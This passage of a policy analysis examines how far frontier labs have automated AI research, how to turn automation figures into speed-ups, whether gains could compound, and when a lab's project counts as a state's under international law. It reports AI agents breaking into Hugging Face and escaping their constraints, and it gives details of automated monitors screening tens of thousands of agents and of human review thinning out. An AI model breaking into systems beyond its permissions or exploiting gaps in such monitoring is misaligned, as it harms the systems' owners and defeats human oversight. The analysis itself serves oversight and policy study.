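No company has published evidence that it is running an intelligence recursion. AI systems write most of the new code at several frontier labs and run many of the experiments, but people still decide what to study. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. The labs' own figures are consistent with this, but they also show that the work changed quickly during 2026. It is much harder to tell from these figures how much faster the research is going.

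### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing its automated research intern compared how long its coding agents ran with how long its staff worked, counting eight hours as a workday for both. Until June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

An agent-workday measures running time, which is a poor guide to output. A researcher who has four agents attempt the same fix and keeps the best attempt uses four times as much agent time for one result. In the comparison, OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more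 than $7,000.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. Since then they have also taken on much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came.

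High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, which fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities. But OpenAI measured the share in tokens, the chunks of text that a model produces, and a decision to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than a program does. Agents could therefore influence many decisions while writing very little about them.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July, although people still stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had far more computing power by then.

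OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it did not estimate by how much. It warned that the overall pace of research was unlikely to rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 per cent figure covers code that went into production, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

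The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

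Outsiders have reason to doubt such surveys. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

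In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explained in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works fully autonomously. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

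According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. These records contain only what people wrote down, so the index may miss spoken conversations in which researchers decided what to try. Anthropic may also rate its own product generously. Both problems should have affected the February and August ratings in much the same way, so they don't make the trend meaningless, but the level of 26 per cent is uncertain.

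Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration of a recursion has about a third as many, though its agents are much faster and more capable. Anthropic already meets one of the two conditions of Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, a huge fleet of agents. The other is full autonomy.

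Most of the checking on those agents is automated. One monitor screens every action before an agent takes it, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Staff also review the work they delegate, so people see far more than 50 results a week. But people could not monitor 30,000 agents without AI to flag what they should check.

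### From a share of the work to a speed-up

A rival government would care more about how much faster Anthropic is working than about Claude's share of the work. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as 1/(1 − *p*) if AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace.

| Share of the work that takes no time | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
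| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time, Anthropic's research would go 1.35 times as fast. For the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, 90 per cent of the work would have to take no time. But neither the 26 per cent nor the other percentages that the labs have published measure *p*, the share of research time that is automated.

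In the formula, *p* is the fraction of working time that people used to spend on the tasks AI now does. Anthropic's index describes the mix of work in August 2026, after AI had changed what the lab does. If a lab does 100 units of work a month and then gets agents to do 35 units of tidying-up that nobody would otherwise have done, agents lead 35 of the 135 units, or 26 per cent, but the original work goes no faster.

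In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. But Favaro and Clark give it as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of human work.

The formula also assumes that automated work takes none of people's time. At AL4, a person still has to write the prompt, supervise, and review the result. Favaro and Clark report that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because the company now produces so much more code. The formula does not account for this growth in people's remaining work.

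In other respects 1.35 is too low, because it leaves out the work that Claude speeds up but does not lead. Suppose the 26 per cent that Claude leads takes no time, the 64 per cent on which it collaborates takes half as long as before, and the last 10 per cent is unchanged. The work then takes 42 per cent of its old time, a speed-up of 2.4 times. The halving is only a guess, but Anthropic could have the same score on its index whether research had not sped up at all or was going more than twice as fast.

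The share of code is even less suitable for the formula. Putting in 80 per cent gives a fivefold speed-up. But if a researcher used to spend 30 per cent of her time writing code, and Claude now does 80 per cent of that instantly, she saves 24 per cent of her time and works about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI's ratio has a similar flaw. Agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76 per cent, which would give a fourfold speed-up that OpenAI does not claim.

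A more direct method is to measure how fast a lab's models are improving. According to Globaia, an educational organisation, METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR's estimate was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Globaia says METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

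The formula gives a doubling if half of the work takes no time. This does not show that Anthropic has automated half of its research, because a lab's models can also improve faster when it buys more chips or hires more people. But if METR, an outside evaluator, is right, progress at Anthropic has accelerated substantially even though the company says that AI works fully autonomously on none of the work it measures. METR had accused Anthropic in May of overlooking this possibility.

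### Research without a score to raise

AI is much better at some parts of research than others, which is one reason the shares are hard to interpret. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Favaro and Clark caution that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison with a person is fair because both start from the same code.

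This test fixes the goal and the score in advance. Favaro and Clark tested judgement differently. They took 129 moments from real work sessions in which an Anthropic researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

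The 64 per cent comes from moments that Favaro and Clark selected because the researcher had made a poor choice, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When they repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on whole research projects. They found two research teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the findings online. They gave the agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, computing power for experiments and web access. The agent had to write its own paper, good enough for a top conference, and the original researchers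 then reviewed it.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs, and did all the engineering without human help. Both sets of reviewers rejected the papers outright, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

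The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the researchers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their budget, so more time or money would probably not have made them succeed.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the experiment shows only what agents could not do in the summer of 2026. It is still the best available evidence on the part of research that OpenAI's agents hardly do and that Anthropic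 describes as people's remaining advantage.

It also explains why the success of Anthropic's safety agents does not settle the matter. People wrote the scoring rubric for that project, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and did so badly.

### Whether the gains feed themselves

Much of the fear of intelligence recursion is that each generation of AI will speed up work on the next, so that gains compound. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a lab added no more people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make better models, which help researchers find better algorithms, but each discovery may also make the next one harder. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on which effect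 is stronger.

Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must be greater than one.

- **The return to research.** This is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put this quantity at 6.5, so a tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
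- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research effort a lab gets from a model that scores one point higher. It is the least known of the three.

With the first two values, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. If a lab adopts a model that is one point better and its research effort rises by 15 per cent, its algorithms eventually become about 15 per cent more efficient. That makes the next model about one point better, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Above 15 per cent, each gain leads to a larger one. If effort rises by only 9 per cent, the first point leads to a little more than half a point, then about a third of a point, and the effect dies away.

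Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity actually rises by about 9 per cent for each point that a model's score improves. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. If the Anthropic staff who claimed a fourfold gain in 2026 were right, their productivity also rose by about 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. A rise of 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

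The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, so the true figure may be below 9 per cent. But they also think the return is rising, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which includes all stages of training. With Ho's estimate and their other values unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a return of 9 per cent would already exceed it. The threshold would be higher if research effort has grown faster than they assume, because each unit of effort would have achieved less. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share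 of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration now or in the near future.

Even a real acceleration might not last. If two parts of a training process each take half of the time and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process runs 1.8 times as fast. Further improvements to that part can't make the process more than twice as fast as it was originally. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect larger gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, than where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

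Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. If a lab had a thousand times as many good ideas but the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. This limit is the main reason to doubt that the recursion Hendrycks and colleagues describe would reach tenfold speed.

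Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is likely to accelerate first in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software, mathematics and games, and more slowly elsewhere. A rival would have less to fear from a state whose AI was far ahead only in mathematics than from one with superhuman AI weapons engineers. But a narrow acceleration could still be destabilising, because whether a hack worked is also easy to check, and Hendrycks and colleagues count highly sophisticated cyberattack among their critical capabilities.

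In this model, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-sustaining acceleration. A lab could remove every person from its research and still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. It could also keep people in charge and reach that acceleration if each new model made them productive enough. A rival that relied on MAIM's trigger and watched only for the absence of people might therefore react to a harmless lab and ignore a dangerous one. To prevent runaway progress, it would have to watch how strongly each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

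### Where assistance would become autonomy

AL5 on Anthropic's scale is a clear threshold for a single task. According to Mint, at AL5 an AI system would identify a problem, work out what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. An observer with access to the records could check whether anybody had intervened. But a lab does thousands of tasks, and the share at AL5 could rise gradually from zero to nearly all of them over several years.

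Field and colleagues found that 17 of the 25 researchers they interviewed expected a gradual progression of this sort. They describe three stages, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then handles parts of a project while people set the overall direction, and finally carries out whole research cycles. Anthropic's "collaborates" and "leads" levels both belong to the second stage. One professor expected competition to push companies into the third stage, and said that once people are the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

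Under the bottleneck formula, the last part of the progression matters most and would be hardest to police. The speed-up goes from 1.35 to 1.45 times when *p* rises from 26 to 31 per cent, but from 10 to 20 times when *p* rises from 90 to 95 per cent. A government that drew a red line at 90 per cent would need to measure *p* to within a point or two, because a lab at 85 per cent would be running at less than seven times its old speed and one at 95 per cent at 20 times. No lab can measure *p* that precisely today, even with full access to its own records.

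Another approach is to ask who decides what counts as an improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers by the role people play. In some systems, a person reviews each change. In others, a test or a second model judges each change automatically, and people audit the results and control what is put into use. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. They found that nearly all the published work kept people in an auditing role and very few systems had a closed loop. They single out systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better", because these have no fixed external standard to keep them on course.

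Asking who chooses the scores that AI systems work towards is a more useful test than counting human approvals. People defined the scores for AlphaEvolve, MiniMax's M2.7 and Anthropic's safety agents, so people set the systems' goals even when nobody intervened for days. A lab whose agents also chose the scores would have given up that control, even if a manager still signed off on each new model. Z.ai's planned system would fall in between, because its models would write both the practice tasks and the programs that mark them, while people would check samples of the data.

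At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they go into the codebase. Favaro and Clark found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on the company's website. Using such a reviewer is sensible, but it also means that people rely on an AI's judgement of what is good enough. If people review a smaller fraction of the code each month because there is too much of it, human approval could become a formality without anybody deciding that it should.

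Outsiders would have trouble seeing this happen. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research the labs have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on whether labs would release models that could accelerate AI research, half expected labs to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected labs to release them. Published measurements could therefore lag well behind the most advanced work.

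Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to its processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own employees, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could examine what happens when researchers overrule AI agents, which no index of automation measures. If researchers regularly overrule the agents, and the agents' work changes as a result, people are still directing it. If nobody has rejected a plan for months, the evaluators would have to find out whether the plans are good or nobody understands them well enough to object.

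## When a company's project counts as a state's

In the strict sense, only a state can make a superintelligence bid, and the labs are companies. Under international law's rules on when a state is responsible for a private body's actions, almost none of the labs' research is attributable to a government. A rival government would more likely ask whether a lab's home state could obtain the results. By that standard, the projects of nearly all the labs count as state projects.

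### The law of attribution

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating a private body's conduct as a state's. A state is generally not responsible for private conduct, but four grounds for attribution could matter to an AI lab.

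- **State organs.** A state is responsible for what its ministries, armed forces and other organs do in their official capacity.
- **Delegated authority.** It is responsible for a company that uses governmental powers under its law, such as a firm that runs prisons.
- **Direction or control.** It is responsible for conduct that private people carry out on its instructions, or under its direction or control.
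- **Adoption.** It is responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The International Court of Justice set a strict test for direction or control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses of civilians acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support of the rebels, which the court found unlawful. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in a 2007 judgment.

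The Commission took a similar view of state-owned companies. A company's conduct does not count as the state's just because the state owns the company, but it may if the state uses its shares to bring about a particular result.

The leading example of adoption is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The court did not attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided it should continue, the militants became agents of the state. According to the Commission, a government that merely supports or endorses private conduct has not adopted it.

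A company's project can count as a state's own and still be lawful. A state breaks international law only if conduct attributed to it also breaches one of its obligations, and no treaty forbids states from automating AI research.

### What a rival would ask

Hendrycks and colleagues pay little attention to who owns a project. They expect governments to see AI as a means to military dominance, and say industry's attempts to keep governments out will not change this. Hendrycks and Khoja place their red line at a fleet of AIs "in a rival state", without specifying who runs it. They also borrow the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to describe what a rival *state* might try to obtain.

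In strategic terms, a company's project counts as a state's if a rival expects the state to gain the results, whoever pays for the research. The state might buy them, order the company to hand them over, or receive them from executives who want their country to win. The rival only has to believe that the government could get the results before anybody else caught up, not that it wants them today. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last months or years, which is plenty of time to pass a law or send in the police.

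A company might also keep the results for itself. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a decisive strategic advantage would go to whichever actor controlled the AI, whether a state or a company. A company with that advantage might be able to defy its own government, so its home state might gain nothing. This would hardly reassure a foreign rival, which would face domination by a company instead of a state.

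Governments already judge foreign companies this way. American limits on chip sales to China apply to private Chinese firms as well as state bodies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on a trade blacklist, saying its research helped modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu disputed this. The department had to show only that the research was likely to benefit the Chinese military, not that Beijing controlled it.

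The drawback of the strategic standard is that a company can do little to fall outside it. Refusing government contracts would not help much if the government could requisition the model anyway.

### A purely private lab

If a lab is funded by investors and sells models to businesses but not to governments, none of its research is attributable to its home state. The state still has a separate duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, which the International Court of Justice described in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed dozens of sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned passing ships.

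This duty depends on what a government knows and what it can reasonably do. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) described it as the start of a run of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints. Hugging Face is an American company, but agents that can break into it could also break into a foreign ministry. If that happened now, Washington could not easily claim it had been unaware of the danger.

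Of the two fears behind MAIM, the duty fits loss of control much better than domination. An AI outside anyone's control could harm people in many countries, and a government that knew of the danger and did nothing might be responsible for failing to act. But a lab that gave its country an overwhelming lead would not have violated another state's rights until somebody used that lead.

A private lab is the least alarming of the four cases by the strategic standard, because the government would have to act before it could benefit. The start-ups Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop are probably the closest American examples. Neither signed the White House accord of September 2026.

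### A lab with defence contracts

Most of the leading American labs have moved beyond this. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions* reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI over battlefield uses of AI, including drone swarms and cyberattacks, and that xAI had just agreed to put its models on classified networks. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was making early use of frontier models tuned for military work.

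Lawyers would assess each act separately. If the Pentagon instructed a company to carry out a cyberattack, the attack would be an act of the United States. The company's research on its next commercial model would not be a US act, even if the Pentagon's fees helped pay for it, just as US funding did not make the contras' operations American. But if a contract ordered the company to automate its AI research, that research would count as the state's act, because the company would be following the state's instructions. The deals The Decoder described were for using AI in war.

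A defence contract matters to a rival state because the company already has software on military networks and staff who know what the armed forces need, so a breakthrough in its laboratory could reach soldiers quickly. A foreign intelligence service would probably not care that the research and defence budgets were separate.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon complicates this case. The company wanted guarantees that the armed forces would not use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until late February to allow unrestricted military use. According to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), he threatened to cancel its contract, designate it a risk to the military supply chain, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every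 federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had lost in court.

This is good evidence that Anthropic was not under the government's control, since a company that refuses an order and accepts the consequences is plainly making its own decisions. But a rival could draw a different lesson, because within days of meeting resistance the American government was threatening to use the law to take what a lab would not sell.

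The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president offer loans to increase production of critical goods and make companies put government orders ahead of others. Presidents have used it for medical supplies in the pandemic and baby formula in 2022. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to require AI companies to share safety test results, under an order that Trump later repealed. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used it to compel a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Taking over a lab's research would go further and would probably end up in court, though the case might take longer than the emergency that prompted the takeover.

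### A lab under a voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of oversight.

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for instance for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to get into computer systems in unintended ways.
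2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single way of testing models. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It adds that turning the steps into law later may make sense. The dangers it names do not include automated AI research.

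CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

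An accord of this kind is close to the opposite of the control that could make a company's conduct attributable to the state. The government does not choose the auditors, the auditors report to the companies' boards, and the companies keep responsibility for their own technology. If a company that signed the accord then started an intelligence recursion, it would not be acting on the government's instructions, and signing would not have given it governmental powers. The accord is better evidence that the United States is trying to prevent harm to others, since it covers AI systems that break into other people's computers. But it is doubtful how much the accord would count, because nothing happens to a company that breaks its promises.

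Trump's signature falls short of adoption because he signed promises about safety controls and did not claim the companies' research as the government's own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," which amounts to encouragement.

The task force that followed looks more threatening from abroad. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. AFP reported that Trump had promised a force modelled on the Space Force,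 a branch of the armed forces. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of America's adversaries.

On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law allows. The new term does not set a technical threshold, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so despite its name the force deals with AI in general, including products that already exist. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* described it as a coordinating body, not a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*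 that it had adopted its charter by mid-October, so the report should appear in about February 2027. It has also told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

A Chinese analyst who knew all this would still have reasons for concern. The head of American intelligence now coordinates policy towards the labs, and his stated purpose is to keep the country first. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Its founding memorandum calls for American leadership in the field to be "safeguarded against compromise" and lists misuse by foreign states among the threats, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will also organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, so companies could become defendants as well as beneficiaries. But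 a government that protects private labs from foreign interference because they keep the country ahead is treating their lead as a national asset, which is most of what the strategic standard requires.

### A government project with requisitioned chips

In the fourth case, the government runs the research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an example based on the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, in which Washington uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound staffed with leading researchers. They point out that many of those researchers would be Chinese nationals and that satellites could easily find the site.

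The project would be an act of the United States under any reading of the Articles. A government department running it would be a state organ, and companies working under the department's orders would be acting on the state's instructions. A rival could easily tell that the United States stood to gain.

Emergency powers are better suited to getting the government chips than to the fight with Anthropic. Putting the government first in line for chips would be an ordinary use of the Defense Production Act, much like its use for medical supplies, whereas forcing a company to remove safety limits from a model would be new. A government that wanted its own project could therefore start by claiming priority on Nvidia's chips, and might not need a lab's consent until it wanted the lab's models or staff.

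No company's project counts as a state's now. But if the government secretly directed which experiments a private lab ran, the research would become attributable to the state, even if the lab's building, brand and ownership stayed the same. Outsiders might not find out for months.

| Case | Attributable to the state? | Would a rival expect the state to gain? | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
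| Purely private lab | No | Possibly, if the state could compel it | Recursive Superintelligence, Discovery Loop |
| Lab with defence contracts | Only work the state directs | Yes, in most cases | OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| Lab under a voluntary accord | No, on that ground alone | Yes, if the state also treats the lab's lead as its own | The six signatories |
| Government project with requisitioned chips | Yes | Yes | None |

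Real companies do not fit these cases in a neat order. OpenAI, Google and xAI belong in both middle rows. Anthropic signed the accord four days after Reuters reported that it had lost its case over military contracts. It is therefore formally closer to the White House than a purely private lab, but has less military work than its competitors.

### Chinese companies

China's large AI companies are mostly private too, but the state is more involved in their ownership. In 2025, investment funds owned by several city governments, including those of Hangzhou and Chengdu, invested in Zhipu. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. Such small holdings, often called golden shares, can give the state more influence than their size suggests.

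None of this is enough to attribute the research to the state. Under the Commission's approach, that would require evidence that the state had used its shares or board seat to direct the research. No such evidence is public for M2.7's work on itself at MiniMax or for Z.ai's plan for a self-training system. If anything, Z.ai's decision to raise $5 billion from investors in Hong Kong suggests an ordinary commercial project.

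The duties that Chinese law imposes on companies matter more to a rival. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches, and requiring a company to hand over what it has is different from ordering it to build something. Still, if Beijing wanted Z.ai's next model, it would have a legal basis for asking, and the company would be unlikely to refuse in public. Anthropic could at least contest its exclusion in American courts. The two countries differ more in how openly a lab can object than in whether the state can obtain its work.

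China's official priorities suggest a different aim from a race to superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through industry, public services and scientific research. Adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents is supposed to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Meeting those targets requires cheap, reliable models more than AI that redesigns itself. But a 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American officials could read that much as Chinese officials might read Clayton's remark about being first.

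Projects at MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba therefore count as China's under the strategic standard, just as those at OpenAI and Google count as the United States'. Under the legal standard, the Chinese companies' research is no more attributable to China than OpenAI's is to the United States, unless evidence appears that the state directed it. A government that applies the legal standard to its own companies and the strategic standard to its rival's will conclude that only the rival is making a bid for superintelligence.

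### Governments that cannot stop their companies

One objection to the strategic standard is that a government cannot be bidding for dominance if it could not stop the companies, because a bid implies a decision. If the labs would automate their research whatever the US government wanted, sabotage would punish the state for something it did not choose, and the threat of sabotage would not deter anyone who could change course.

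This is partly true of the United States. The accord is voluntary, Congress has not given any agency the power to halt a training run, and Anthropic defied the Defense Secretary. American companies can also challenge the government in court, and they sometimes win.

But a government that says it cannot act must explain why it has not tried to gain the ability. Albania could not excuse its failure to act in the Corfu Channel, because it knew about the mines and had time to give a warning. Washington has known about the labs' plans since they published them, and it has acted quickly when it wanted something from a lab. AFP reports that Trump resists tighter regulation partly because a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage. A president who leaves the labs alone for that reason has made a choice about national power, and Beijing can reasonably treat his tolerance as consent.

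A government's consent to a company's project does not by itself make the project a bid by that government. Governments tolerate many things they have not planned, and American law generally lets companies do whatever nobody has forbidden. If tolerance were enough, every country with a capable lab and no ban would be making a bid, and the word would apply equally to cautious and aggressive governments. And the surest way for a government to show that it had not consented would be to take control of the labs, which would make their research attributable to it.

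The *Nicaragua* judgment suggests a fairer approach. The court held the United States responsible for its own acts, but not for everything the contras did. A rival could likewise judge the home government by its own acts rather than by the labs' experiments. Those acts include the contracts it signs, the chips it steers towards particular labs, the limits it refuses to set and the reasons it gives. On that evidence, the United States and China are both backing private companies in the hope of staying ahead. Neither has publicly taken over a project to automate AI research. If either government wanted to show that it was not bidding for superintelligence, it could promise, in the talks they agreed to hold in September, to tell the other before taking over such a project.

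## Whether commercial labs are seeking dominance

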